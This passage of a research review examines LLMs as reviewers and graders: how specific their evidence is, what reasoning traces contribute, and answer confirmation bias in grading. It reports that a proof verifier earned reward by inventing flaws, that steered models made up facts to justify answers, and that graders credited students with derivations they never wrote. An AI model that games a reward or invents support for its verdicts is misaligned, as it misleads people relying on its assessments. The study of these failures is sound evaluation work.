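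A count of references is an imperfect measure of evidence. One sample review, generated by DeepSeek-V3, includes the objection that a paper's user studies had only ten people per group. An author can check this in seconds, but it doesn't count as a reference because it names no table or section, while a pointless "see Section 4" would. To test the measure, Żurawicki and colleagues compared it with scores from RevUtil, a model trained to rate review comments. For the generated reviews, the number of references correlated at 0.39 with how specifically the comments were tied to the paper, but at only 0.20 with how verifiable they were. The count is therefore some indication of whether a reviewer engages with the paper, but a much weaker indication of whether the criticisms hold up.

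In *Unveiling the merits and defects of LLMs in automatic review generation*, Li and colleagues (2025) instead counted entities, the specific things a text mentions, such as a method or a dataset. The weaknesses written by GPT-4o, a standard model, named 59.42% fewer entities than those written by human reviewers. This fits the low counts for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma, but without a reasoning model matched to GPT-4o, we can't tell whether reasoning would have closed the gap.

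### Reasons and evidence

A critic can also give reasons for a criticism without pointing to anything in the paper. *Beyond Human-Likeness* examines this in reviews of 11,560 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, comparing the human reviews with reviews by Gemma 3 27B, a standard model. It uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument, in which data are the evidence for a claim and a warrant is the reasoning that connects the two. Each weakness receives a depth score from 1 to 5:

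$$D = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if it answers a counter-argument} \\ 4 & \text{if it gives backing for its reasoning} \\ 3 & \text{if it gives a warrant} \\ 2 & \text{if it gives data} \\ 1 & \text{if it only makes a claim} \end{cases}$$

The highest element present in a criticism determines its score. A criticism that explains itself but cites nothing scores 3, while one that cites a table without further comment scores 2. Gemma averaged 1.75 and the human reviewers 1.58. Most of the difference came from warrants, which were 12 percentage points more common in the weaknesses Gemma listed. Gemma's higher average therefore suggests that it explained its criticisms more, but not necessarily that it cited more evidence.

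The human reviewers were better at choosing what to criticise. Of the weaknesses they identified, 45.1% concerned higher-order matters, such as a paper's assumptions, contribution or significance, compared with 37.9% of those Gemma identified. Gemma wrote more about procedure.

Gemma also did the labelling, but not very reliably. People who checked 150 weaknesses agreed with Gemma on whether a weakness contained this kind of reasoning in only 65.3% of cases, compared with 88.7% for another model, Qwen3-32B. Most of the main differences kept the same direction when Qwen3-32B replaced Gemma for the writing, the labelling or both, so Gemma's labelling errors are less likely to explain those differences.

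Together with the reference counts, these results suggest that standard models' criticisms often lack specifics rather than argument. An author may understand an objection and still not know which passage prompted it.

### Scientists' ratings of the evidence

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) assessed the quality of the evidence, which neither kind of count can establish. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI reviewers running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI reviewers read the manuscripts as they were before peer review.

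The scientists rated each criticism in up to three steps:

1. They first judged whether its main point was correct and clearly stated. A single incorrect component was enough to fail it.
2. If it passed, they rated it as significant, marginally significant or not significant.
3. If it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether "evidence or concrete reasoning" supported it well.

They also picked the best and worst human reviews of each paper. The table shows percentages averaged across papers. The evidence column covers only criticisms that reached the third step, and the last column gives the share of all criticisms that were correct, fully significant and well evidenced.

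| Reviewer | Correct | Well evidenced | Met all three criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3 | 92.2 | 48.2 |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1 | 89.7 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2 | 97.1 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7 | 96.5 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9 | 89.5 | 50.2 |

GPT-5.2 met all three criteria more often than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, even though more of its criticisms were wrong. When their criticisms were correct, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also scored about five percentage points higher on evidence than that reviewer. Both differences are only just statistically significant. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored slightly lower on evidence than the top-rated reviewer, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

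Better evidence accounts for only about two points of GPT-5.2's 11-point overall lead over the top-rated human. The rest comes from a larger share of its criticisms being both correct and fully significant. When the ratings from all papers are pooled, 58.8% of GPT-5.2's criticisms met those two criteria, compared with 50.0% for the top-rated human. When sufficient evidence is also required, the figures fall to 58.6% and 47.8%.

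False criticisms never reach the third step, where evidence is rated, so backing them with irrelevant quotations does not lower a reviewer's evidence rating. One way to correct for this is to measure the share of all criticisms that were correct, worth keeping in the review and well evidenced. By this measure, GPT-5.2 scores 78.1%, Claude Opus 4.5 75.6%, the top-rated human 73.5% and Gemini 3.0 Pro 70.7%. GPT-5.2 keeps its lead over the top-rated human, but Claude Opus 4.5's lead falls to about two points.

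The evidence ratings also left little room for any reviewer to stand out, since even the lowest-rated human reviews scored 89.7%. A second scientist rated the criticisms of 27 papers and agreed with the first on evidence in 88.0% of cases. When nearly every rating is "sufficient", two raters will agree that often largely by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues prefer another statistic, which handles lopsided ratings differently and gives 0.86. Both are legitimate, but the low kappa means that the scientists seldom agreed on which criticisms were poorly supported, and those criticisms matter most for comparing models.

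The study didn't include a standard language model. All three AI reviewers ran at high reasoning effort, so the results show how reasoning models compare with people, but not what the reasoning contributed. The AI reviewers could also use tools to open the paper's supplementary files, run its code and search the web, with the publishers' sites blocked so that they couldn't find the published version or its reviews.

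An AI reviewer with those tools argued that a central calculation in a molecular simulation paper could fail when the simulated molecular shapes were too similar. It quoted the paper's description of the calculation, the line of the paper's code that performs it without any safeguard, and a warning in the software library's documentation. It also reported that running the code on such a case produced an error. Much of this excellent evidence came from opening and running a file, and a standard model with the same tools might have found some of it too.

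The scientists singled out this use of code in 28 comments. One wrote that they don't regularly check code because it would take too much time. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were points that no human reviewer had raised. The scientists rated 93.5% of these as well evidenced, almost the same share as for the points that human reviewers had also raised.

### The effect of asking for quotations

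Some of the AI reviewers' advantage on evidence may come from their instructions. They were told to quote exact sentences from the paper, its code or other literature, and to explain in five to seven sentences why each was a problem. They were also told that experts would check their claims. The journals' reviewers had no such format. One reviewer of the molecular simulation paper named a figure and suggested another method for comparison, without quoting anything.

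The instructions can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.0 Pro had the same prompt and effort setting but did no better on evidence than the top-rated human reviewer. A prompt can make a model supply quotations, but the model still has to find ones that support its point.

Kim and colleagues used their data to build a benchmark in which an AI judge applies the three criteria to new reviews. It allows a comparison of two reviewing tools running on the same model, Claude Opus 4.7. The judge found that 57.6% of criticisms from OpenAIReview, a publicly available tool, met all three criteria, compared with 71.5% for Kim and colleagues' own tool, which requires quotations. OpenAIReview also made more criticisms per paper (18.6 against 4.7), and a tool that lists fewer problems can include only its best ones. But when Kim and colleagues raised their tool's limit from five criticisms to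 15, using GPT-5.4, the share meeting all three criteria rose slightly, from 93.8% to 95.5%. The limit may therefore matter less than the rest of the set-up.

However, the AI judge probably accepts too many criticisms. It accepted 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms on the benchmark's 78 papers, whereas the scientists had accepted an average of 60.0% across 81 papers. Kim and colleagues note that the judge is too lenient towards criticisms with a lot of technical detail, which resembles the concreteness bias of other LLM judges.

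Prompts can change how much evidence a model offers even when they don't ask for quotations. Żurawicki and colleagues gave every model two prompts, a short one based on reviewing guidelines and a longer one that describes each section of the review. Their table above shows results from the longer prompt, with which GPT-5 made about three times as many references as DeepSeek-V3. With the short prompt, GPT-5 made more than ten times as many, averaging 1.59 per review to DeepSeek-V3's 0.15.

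The Gemma study found an even larger effect on argument. Its second prompt asked the model to review as an expert would and consider whether claims, methods and evidence fit together. On a sample of 600 papers, Gemma's average depth score rose from 1.77 to 2.96, compared with a human average of 1.58. The share of its weaknesses aimed at higher-order matters rose only from 37.7% to 40.6%, still below the human figure of 44.6%. *Beyond Human-Likeness* interprets this as a change in form more than in judgement. The gain in depth required neither retraining nor a reasoning phase, so a difference of this size between two models' reviews need not come from either.

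Comparing models without requesting evidence measures how often each model cites it without being asked. If the prompt requires a quotation for every criticism, both models will usually supply one, so the comparison is then about whether the quotations support the criticisms. A user who can choose the prompt will care more about the second comparison.

### False criticisms with accurate quotations

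An AI reviewer can quote a paper accurately and still make a false criticism. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed a paper that projects future air pollution in China and objected that the paper had not corrected a known bias in climate models, which underestimate fine-particle pollution there. It quoted a sentence about calculating future concentrations and commented that the paper does not discuss bias correction. The models do have this bias, and the quotation seems to be genuine. But the paper describes a correction in detail elsewhere, including an equation, and the scientist who rated the criticism gave the line numbers where it appears.

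Of 260 comments in which the scientists described a weakness of the AI reviewers, 37 were about claims that something was missing when it was in the paper. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to how the AI reviewers handle long material. When the paper, its supplements and its code are too long for a model to process at once, the system summarises the earlier parts and loses details. If they are right, more reasoning at the end would not necessarily help, because the model would be reasoning from an incomplete summary.

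Many criticisms in peer review are about omissions, such as a missing comparison or an unreported setting. A format built on quotations suits these criticisms poorly, because no single quotation can show that a paper leaves something out. The reviewer has to search the whole paper to establish that, and the reader of the review can't see whether they did.

Other criticisms were factually correct but out of place. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough of its analysis settings for outsiders to reproduce the result, and quoted the passage describing how the authors set them. The scientist agreed that the settings were absent but called the criticism irrelevant, because experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, normally keep such material internal. Misjudging a field's customs was the most frequent complaint about the AI reviewers, with 54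 comments. Quoting more of the paper would not have prevented this mistake, because the custom isn't written there.

The AI reviewers' criticisms were incorrect or unclear at least twice as often as those of the top-rated human. In the pooled ratings, the rates were 13.1% for GPT-5.2, 15.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 17.4% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, compared with 6.4% for the human. The review format called for quotations with all of these criticisms, so a study that only counted quotations would have recorded them as well supported.

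### Flaws that the reviews missed

Rating the criticisms in a review can't show what the review missed. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested for such omissions by planting flaws in sound papers and checking whether the reviews changed.

The researchers describe a paper's reasoning as a chain in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support the main finding. A language model extracted this chain from each of 133 published papers on AI and language processing, then broke one of its links. Some edits turned a correlation into a causal claim or removed a condition from a finding. Others added a result that the experiments had never produced. For example, one edit added "an even greater improvement of 7%" to a paper whose method had improved accuracy by 5%. Still others weakened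 a result so that it no longer justified the conclusion, for instance by changing a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807.

A careful reader could detect most of these flaws from the paper alone, without knowing the field's literature. The reader could then cite the two passages that no longer agree as specific evidence for a criticism.

Any edit may change a generated review a little, so Dycke and Gurevych also made harmless changes, such as switching to British spelling or adding small grammatical errors. They then measured how much each kind of edit changed three features of the reviews: the number of comments on soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score. To rank the reviewers, they calculated for each feature

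$$z = \frac{|\text{average effect of flaws} - \text{average effect of harmless edits}|}{\text{standard deviation of the effect of harmless edits}}$$

and averaged it over the three. A reviewer that reacts no more to a broken argument than to British spelling has a $z$ of zero.

None of the automatic reviewers reacted significantly more to the flaws than to the harmless edits on any of the three features, and the highest $z$ was 0.126. As a check, Dycke and Gurevych simulated an ideal reviewer by paraphrasing an existing review, adding a comment on the planted flaw and lowering the score. The simulated reviewer reached a $z$ of 1.702, and the difference was significant on all three features.

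Most of the models tested were standard ones, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Phi-4. The paper calls two others, DeepSeek-14B and DeepSeek-V3, reasoning models, but V3 is a standard model by this report's definition. DeepSeek-14B scored 0.063 with a generic prompt and 0.051 with a conference's reviewing guidelines, almost the same as GPT-4o-mini's 0.063 and 0.053. DeepReviewer, a model trained for reviewing partly on synthetic examples of reasoning, scored 0.042. These results show no sign that reasoning helped, though the models are small by the standards of late 2026 and no two of them form a matched pair.

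The result is striking but doesn't prove that the reviewers missed every flaw. Their reviews varied a great deal even after harmless edits. Dycke and Gurevych found that the overlap between statements in the original and new reviews ranged from 0.27 to 0.57, where 1 means identical content. With that much variation, a reviewer that caught a minority of the flaws might not stand out. The simulated reviewer was easier to detect because it mentioned every flaw and otherwise left the review unchanged. Some of the planted flaws were also debatable. Human checkers judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged a paper's soundness, but they agreed only weakly with one another, partly because some edits did little more than insert the word "significant".

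Zhang and Abernethy (2025) obtained a more favourable result with real errors. They used withdrawn papers whose authors had reported the problems, and had language models judge whether the generated reviews identified them. Dycke and Gurevych put the discovery rate at around 40% for GPT-4o-mini. They suggest that many of those errors, unlike the planted flaws, tested recall more than reasoning, since a model that has seen the softmax function (a standard formula in machine learning) thousands of times can notice a mistake in it without following the paper's argument.

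If they are right, the two studies measured different skills, and thinking should help most with the one on which automatic reviewers failed, because it requires keeping track of a claim while checking it against a result several pages away. In 15 comments, the scientists in the *Nature* study credited the AI reviewers with something similar, spotting mismatches between a paper's abstract, methods and results. Those reviewers were newer and more capable models than any Dycke and Gurevych tested, and they had high reasoning effort and could go back to the files. But the comments record only successes, and because nobody had planted errors in the papers in the *Nature* study, there is no way to tell how many mismatches the AI reviewers missed.

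## How thinking first could produce better-supported criticism

If thinking first leads to better-supported criticism, it could do so in at least four ways. The last column of the table gives a finding that would count against each.

| Mechanism | Input | Steps | Output | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the criteria | The instructions and the work | List what matters and how much, then assess the work on each point | Criticisms that appeal to a stated standard | Judges do as well or better without the list |
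| Going back to the source | The work and a suspicion about it | Search for relevant passages and copy them into the trace | A passage to cite | Quotations are no more accurate after thinking |
| Solving the task independently | The problem | Work out an answer, then compare it with the one under review | The step where the two diverge, with a correction | The critic rejects sound work because its own answer is wrong |
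| Filtering objections | A draft list of objections | Check each against the work and drop those that fail | Fewer objections, more of them true | False objections survive as often as true ones |

### What a trace can change

All four mechanisms assume that the critique depends on the trace as well as on the work. In symbols:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the work the model is judging, $z$ is a trace and $y$ is a critique. The model writes trace $z$ with probability $p(z \mid x)$ and then writes critique $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x, z)$. The sum covers every trace the model might write.

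Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning traces identify the table that contradicts a paper's main claim. The critique cites sound evidence 80% of the time after such a trace and 30% of the time after any other. Overall, it cites sound evidence in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60% of cases. Thinking could raise that figure by making the model more likely to find the table, or more likely to cite sound evidence once it has found it.

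The formula doesn't show that thinking helps, because that depends on how often the same model cites sound evidence without a trace, which is a separate number. The formula also holds for any text that comes before the critique, including nonsense, and even when the critique doesn't depend on the trace, in which case $p(y \mid x, z)$ is the same for every $z$.

A model normally writes only one trace per answer. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) approximated the sum over all possible traces by sampling 32 for each comparison and using them to settle on one verdict. This raised accuracy from 59.8% to 61.3% for an 8-billion-parameter judge and from 69.6% to 70.4% for a 70-billion-parameter one. The small gains suggest that most wrong verdicts came from mistakes the judges tended to repeat across traces, rather than from one unlucky trace.

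### Restating the criteria

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges to write their own criteria before comparing two answers to a chat question. In one example, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge with less training preferred the first answer because its list was comprehensive and well organised. The RM-R1 judge gave accuracy the most weight, at 40%, and objected that the list included "painful red or yellow skin lesions" and "vision loss", which it considered not typical of the disease. The accuracy criterion led the judge to cite specific evidence, but its objection to vision loss is doubtful, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina.

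Writing criteria made the verdicts only slightly more accurate. Reinforcement learning alone raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench from 85.8% to 89.5%, and adding the instruction to write criteria raised it to 90.1%.

Self-written criteria can also make a model's judgments less accurate. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Rubrics* that such criteria lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 57.04% to 50.63%. In a sample of the failures, 34.2% involved missing criteria and 24.1% involved criteria that were misaligned or too rigid. This was a hard test of the mechanism because the model wrote its criteria from the question alone, before it saw the answers. A reasoning model can normally read the work first and fit its criteria to it.

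Good criteria help a great deal. When Yue and colleagues gave the same model reusable instructions that a stronger model had derived from 100 judged cases in each subject, its accuracy reached 70.48%. But the benefit depends on the criteria being right, and a model that misunderstands a field's standards will probably restate them wrongly.

### Going back to the source

Two experiments on counting suggest that going back over a paper helps a language model, even though the model can already draw on all of it while writing.

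In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven models a series of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. When the models answered immediately, they did little better than guessing and gave far too much weight to the last few letters. When they thought first about the same letters, they weighted every position almost equally. In the reasoning traces the researchers inspected, the models went through the letters again and wrote down running counts. If a model with this weakness reviewed a paper without thinking, it might base its criticisms too heavily on the final pages.

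Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, scattered up to 20 short records through passages of up to 20,000 tokens and asked models to count them. Thinking raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points across 12 comparisons. The models they examined in detail spread their attention over all the records at once without thinking, but picked out and listed one record at a time with it.

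Each of those steps can fail. If a model misses any given record with probability $\gamma$, it counts all $N$ correctly with a probability of about $(1-\gamma)^N$. With a miss rate of 2%, it counts 20 records correctly 67% of the time, and the miss rate rises as the text gets longer. This may be one reason the AI reviewers in the *Nature* study sometimes claimed that something was missing from a paper when it was there.

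Shan and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they turned thinking off and told the model to list the records before counting. The benefit may therefore come from writing the items down, which a standard model can also do when prompted.

But finding a passage and quoting it accurately are different skills. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) gave models a long table that paired numbers with random strings of characters. In texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B with thinking on gave the right string 72.9% of the time when the prompt named the number. When it had to solve a maths problem to get the number, its accuracy fell to 53.4%. Supplying the correct number and the start of the table row partway through the reasoning trace didn't help, which suggests the model was failing to copy the string rather than to find it. With thinking off, the model got 82.2% of the direct lookups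 right, about nine points more than with thinking on.

This kind of result would count against the mechanism, although random strings are harder to copy than English sentences and larger models may copy better. Whitecross and Rahimi's remedy is to let the model, while it is quoting, produce only words that continue an exact passage. This guarantees that the quoted words appear in the source or in the model's own earlier text, but not that they support the criticism.

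### Solving the task independently

In the earlier problem about the price of razors, a critic that calculates the price itself can look for the step where the student's calculation differs from its own, and use its own calculation as evidence. If it skips this comparison, it has established only that the answer is wrong, and it may attribute the error to the coupon.

Judges can learn this method without direct instruction. Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded their judges only for correct verdicts, yet in their traces the judges began to write their own reference answers, set criteria and recheck each response. Chen and colleagues instead prompted their model to sort questions by type and to solve reasoning questions itself before judging. Accuracy on the reasoning questions rose from 94.2% to 96.3%.

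The method suits maths and code better than it suits most peer review, because a reviewer can rarely redo a paper's experiments. It can also introduce errors when the critic's solution is wrong.

### Filtering objections

Suppose a model drafts 20 objections to a paper, of which 8 are true. It then checks each one against the text, and the check keeps 90% of the true objections and 30% of the false ones. On average, 7.2 true and 3.6 false objections remain. Precision, the share of objections that are true, rises from 40% to 67%, at a cost of 0.8 true objections. The ratio of true to false objections is multiplied by the ratio of the two keep rates:

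$$\frac{\text{true objections kept}}{\text{false objections kept}} = \frac{8}{12} \times \frac{0.9}{0.3} = 2$$

When the check is no better than chance, it keeps true and false objections at the same rate, so precision doesn't change. If it keeps half of 8 true and 12 false objections, 4 true and 6 false ones remain. The critique is shorter and looks more selective, but its precision is still 40% and half of the true objections are gone.

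A check can also be worse than chance. If false objections tend to include more impressive detail, a judge that favors concrete detail might keep 80% of the false objections and only 60% of the true ones, which would lower precision from 40% to 33%.

A second check helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. If it kept true and false objections at the original rates, and its errors were independent, about 6.5 true and 1.1 false objections would remain, for a precision of 86%. But if the false objections survived the first check because the model misread a passage, and it repeats the misreading, the second check removes none of them.

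There is some evidence that models are poor at checking their own work. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same answer tended to call it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. Models may check even less when the input is long. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), the part of the trace after the first candidate answer was 36.1% shorter with a long input, and models were more likely to stop at that answer without further checks. Papers are long, so a reviewer model may check its objections less than results on short maths problems would suggest.

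A separate second pass seems to help. *Think Twice* (2025) describes a judge that notes possible flaws and then reconsiders them. Without the second pass, its score on one benchmark fell by 3.7 percentage points, and it gave too much weight to small flaws.

Filtering out bad objections doesn't by itself add evidence to the good ones, but it can if the filter requires each objection to include evidence. A prompt in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) accepts an objection to a mathematical solution only if it quotes the exact text, explains why the step fails and shows how the failure damages the result. A gap in the solution counts only if filling it would take real work.

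### What happens when researchers remove or replace the reasoning

Two studies from January 2026 tested whether the reasoning itself contributes to the result. In *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to write out its reasoning and then score scientific writing. When they removed the instructions and examples that prompted the reasoning, the average accuracy of their best version, SciRM-Ref, fell by 8 percentage points.

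Most of that drop came from one task, in which the model decides whether two summaries agree about a paper's novelty. Accuracy there fell by 25 points, from 74%. But the test has only 76 pairs, and 56 of them agree, so always answering "agree" would also have scored 74%. The drop therefore shows that the model does badly without reasoning, but not that it does well when it reasons. SciRM-Ref had also learned to score only after reasoning, so some of the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format of scoring without it.

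In the task most relevant to substantiation, the model rates review comments on qualities such as how closely they refer to the paper and whether they back up their claims. Removing the reasoning lowered performance on this task by only 5 points. The task measures how well a model recognises good support in someone else's review, and the study did not test whether reasoning leads a model to provide such support itself.

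Şahinuç and colleagues also compared traces from different models. Qwen2.5 without their training tended to go beyond the criteria, for example by treating advice that a review comment only implied as if it were stated. SciRM, which had only the first of their two training stages, could focus on a description of a paper as incremental and overlook explicit statements that it was novel. SciRM-Ref kept closer to the criteria. These examples fit the first mechanism in the table, but all the models reasoned before scoring, so the differences come from training.

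Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, tested whether the content of a reasoning trace matters or only its length and style. They recorded traces from five open-weight models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, then fed each trace back to the model and made it answer immediately. For comparison, they replaced the trace with other text of the same length. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy relative to no trace, as a range across models and question sets.

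| Text in the place of the trace | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace for a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| The model's own trace with its tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 |

A trace for a different question has the same style as a real one, with steps, checks and second thoughts, but it helped little at best and sometimes did serious harm. This supports Ballon and colleagues' view that most of the gain comes from content relevant to the question, but it doesn't show how that content helps. Accuracy rose fastest over the last 40% of the trace, where a model has often already stated its answer, so part of the gain may come from giving the model its own conclusion.

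Relevant content in a trace can also mislead a model. On the harder question set, 7% to 11% of answers were right without a trace but wrong with one. In another test, a second, usually stronger model received the first 80% of a trace that had led to a wrong answer. It gave the same wrong answer 50% to 66% of the time when it had to respond immediately, and 30% to 57% of the time when it could continue reasoning. A false objection early in a trace might similarly persist.

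### Detail as a learned style

The rival explanation is that training teaches reasoning models to write detailed answers, whether or not they check anything. A model trained on many thorough-looking responses may cite tables and quote sentences because such responses usually do.

Models can learn the form of reasoning separately from its accuracy. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found that QwQ's traces have the same main parts as DeepSeek-R1's, including a step that verifies the result. Developers often train smaller models on such traces. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found that traces with factual errors can still be effective training material if the pattern of reasoning is intact. One such trace starts its calculation from the wrong number and reaches a wrong answer, but follows the same steps as a correct trace. A model could similarly learn to go through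 the steps of verification without catching errors.

Training can also change the evidence in a critique without changing the verdicts. Shao and colleagues first rewarded their proof verifier for giving the right score, but noticed that it could earn full reward while inventing flaws. They then added a reward for identifying real flaws that justified the score. The rated quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores became no more accurate. The size of the gain is uncertain because the model that rated the analyses had also supplied the reward. Still, the gain came from changing the training reward rather than from switching thinking on.

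Instructions can produce the same appearance. RM-R1's critiques contain quotations partly because its prompt provides special tags for them.

The multiple-choice experiment doesn't rule out the style account, because a one-letter answer has no room for style.

A model may also decide first and find reasons afterwards. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could often predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity to push the model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes made up facts to justify the answer. A critic that worked this way would produce specific evidence for whatever verdict it had already reached.

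Comparing a hybrid model's critiques with thinking on and off could distinguish the two accounts. If the detail is a learned style, the number of citations should be about the same in both modes, and false criticisms should be as detailed as true ones. If the model actually checks its criticisms in the trace, a larger share of them should be false with thinking off, even if the number of citations stays the same.

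Turning thinking off may not stop a model from reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that models with thinking turned off often still reason in the visible answer, and do so more on open-ended questions than on yes-or-no ones. A review is open-ended, so a model with thinking off might do some of its checking in the review itself.

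## When a model solves the problem instead of checking the argument

A critic that works out its own answer can use it to find the step where a solution goes wrong. But if its answer matches the solution's, the critic may approve the solution without checking whether the argument holds. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested for this failure by having reasoning models grade maths solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. They call the tendency to accept such solutions "answer confirmation bias". They first released the study in June 2026 and have since revised it.

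### Right answers with faulty arguments

Sun and colleagues took problems and correct solutions from GSM8K, which contains primary-school word problems, and MATH, which contains competition problems. They introduced one of four flaws into each solution but left the final answer unchanged. They called the resulting 1,001 solutions VAIR, short for "valid answer, invalid reasoning".

A problem from their grading instructions can illustrate all four flaws. In a class of 24 students, half are reading, a third are playing board games and the rest are doing homework. How many are doing homework? A sound solution is to calculate that 12 students are reading and 8 are playing, add these to get 20, and subtract 20 from 24 to get 4.

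| Flaw | How it would look in this problem | Solutions in VAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | The question no longer gives the class size or the fractions, but the solution uses them anyway | 258 |
| Shuffled reasoning | The solution begins with 24 − 20 = 4 and only later explains the 20 | 259 |
| Missing reasoning | The solution finds the 12 readers and goes straight to 4 doing homework | 228 |
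| Circular reasoning | The solution says the number must be 4 because only 4 fits the class | 256 |

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the circular solutions, and the researchers checked all 1,001 by hand. There are also two control sets of 861 solutions each, one with sound reasoning and right answers, the other with flawed reasoning and wrong answers. A grader that solved each problem and compared only the answers would grade every control correctly and every VAIR solution incorrectly.

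A low score on VAIR doesn't prove that a model took this shortcut, however. Suppose a grader compares only the answers in a share $s$ of cases, and otherwise finds and penalises the flaw with probability $d$. Its accuracy is then

$$\text{accuracy on VAIR} = (1-s)\,d$$

A grader could score 50% by skipping the argument half the time, or by always reading it but missing or excusing half the flaws. More thorough checking would help in the first case, but the second may require a better standard for what counts as a flaw.

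### How models and people scored

The graders marked each solution from 0 to 3. Sun and colleagues counted a grade as correct if a sound solution received a 3 or a flawed one received anything less. All nine graders were reasoning models running at high effort, and they solved at least 94.7% of the original problems themselves. They gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and marked down at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers, but they did much worse on VAIR.

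| Grader | Share of VAIR solutions marked down |
|---|---|
| o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |
| People | 74.5% |

The human participants were 195 adults in the US, who solved 80.8% of the problems they attempted. Their accuracy was 6.3 percentage points lower on VAIR than on solving the problems, while the gap was at least 11 points for Claude Fable 5 and 69 for o1.

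This comparison is a little unfair to the models. The people graded only problems based on GSM8K, while the models also graded the harder MATH solutions, where they did worse. People were also stricter in general, and marked down about 17% of the sound solutions. Claude Fable 5 separated good arguments from bad ones better than people did. It gave full marks to 16.6% of the VAIR solutions, compared with 25.5% for people, and to at least 90.5% of the sound ones, compared with 83.1% for people.

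The models caught most of the circular arguments, but many struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly when a step was missing. People were also close to chance on missing steps, so it is unclear whether such a solution should lose marks. Teachers often accept a skipped subtraction. The grading instructions list "logical leaps" as a fault, but none of the six worked examples shows one. The models' failures on shuffled steps are harder to excuse, because one of the examples gives a shuffled solution only 1 out of 3.

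People spent less time grading than solving, as expected if checking is easier, but the models used more tokens to grade VAIR solutions than to solve the problems. The grading prompt asks for a step-by-step assessment, which may account for some of the extra tokens. Still, the models clearly didn't fail for lack of opportunity to think.

### Support the student never gave

One of the problems says that Jeff has twice as many toy cars as trucks and 60 vehicles in total, and asks for the number of trucks. The flawed solution appeals to a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and declares that the answer is necessarily 20. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. It praised the student's explanation as equivalent to the following equation, and concluded that the student had provided sufficient mathematical reasoning:

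$$t + 2t = 60 \;\Rightarrow\; 3t = 60 \;\Rightarrow\; t = 20$$

The student never wrote this equation. GPT-6 Astra supplied the derivation and credited the student with it. The student does note that 20, doubled for the cars, completes the set of 60, so GPT-6 Astra had some basis for its reading. But this only confirms that 20 fits, and the student never explains how to arrive at it.

This support for the judgement is specific and well argued, but it is false. Someone who checked only the algebra would find nothing wrong, because they would see the mistake only if they looked for the derivation in the student's text.

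DeepSeek-R1 did something similar with a solution to a problem about a 60-mile bike ride, in which Henry stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives 25 miles as the distance between the stops. R1 identified that the solution never mentions the 15 miles, but wrote that the student must have used the figure "internally", and gave full marks. In both cases the invented support favours the work under review, so a critic with this habit would leave out justified criticisms.

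### Does the right answer cause the mistake?

Sun and colleagues looked for the cause in three ways. First, they had Claude Haiku 5.5 classify the graders' reasoning traces, or summaries of the traces when developers hide the originals. Haiku labelled whether the grader solved the problem independently or followed the student's steps, and whether it missed the flaw, noticed something odd and excused it, or penalised it. Graders often solved the problem themselves, and they often missed or excused flaws when the student's answer was right. The excuses largely disappeared when the answer was wrong.

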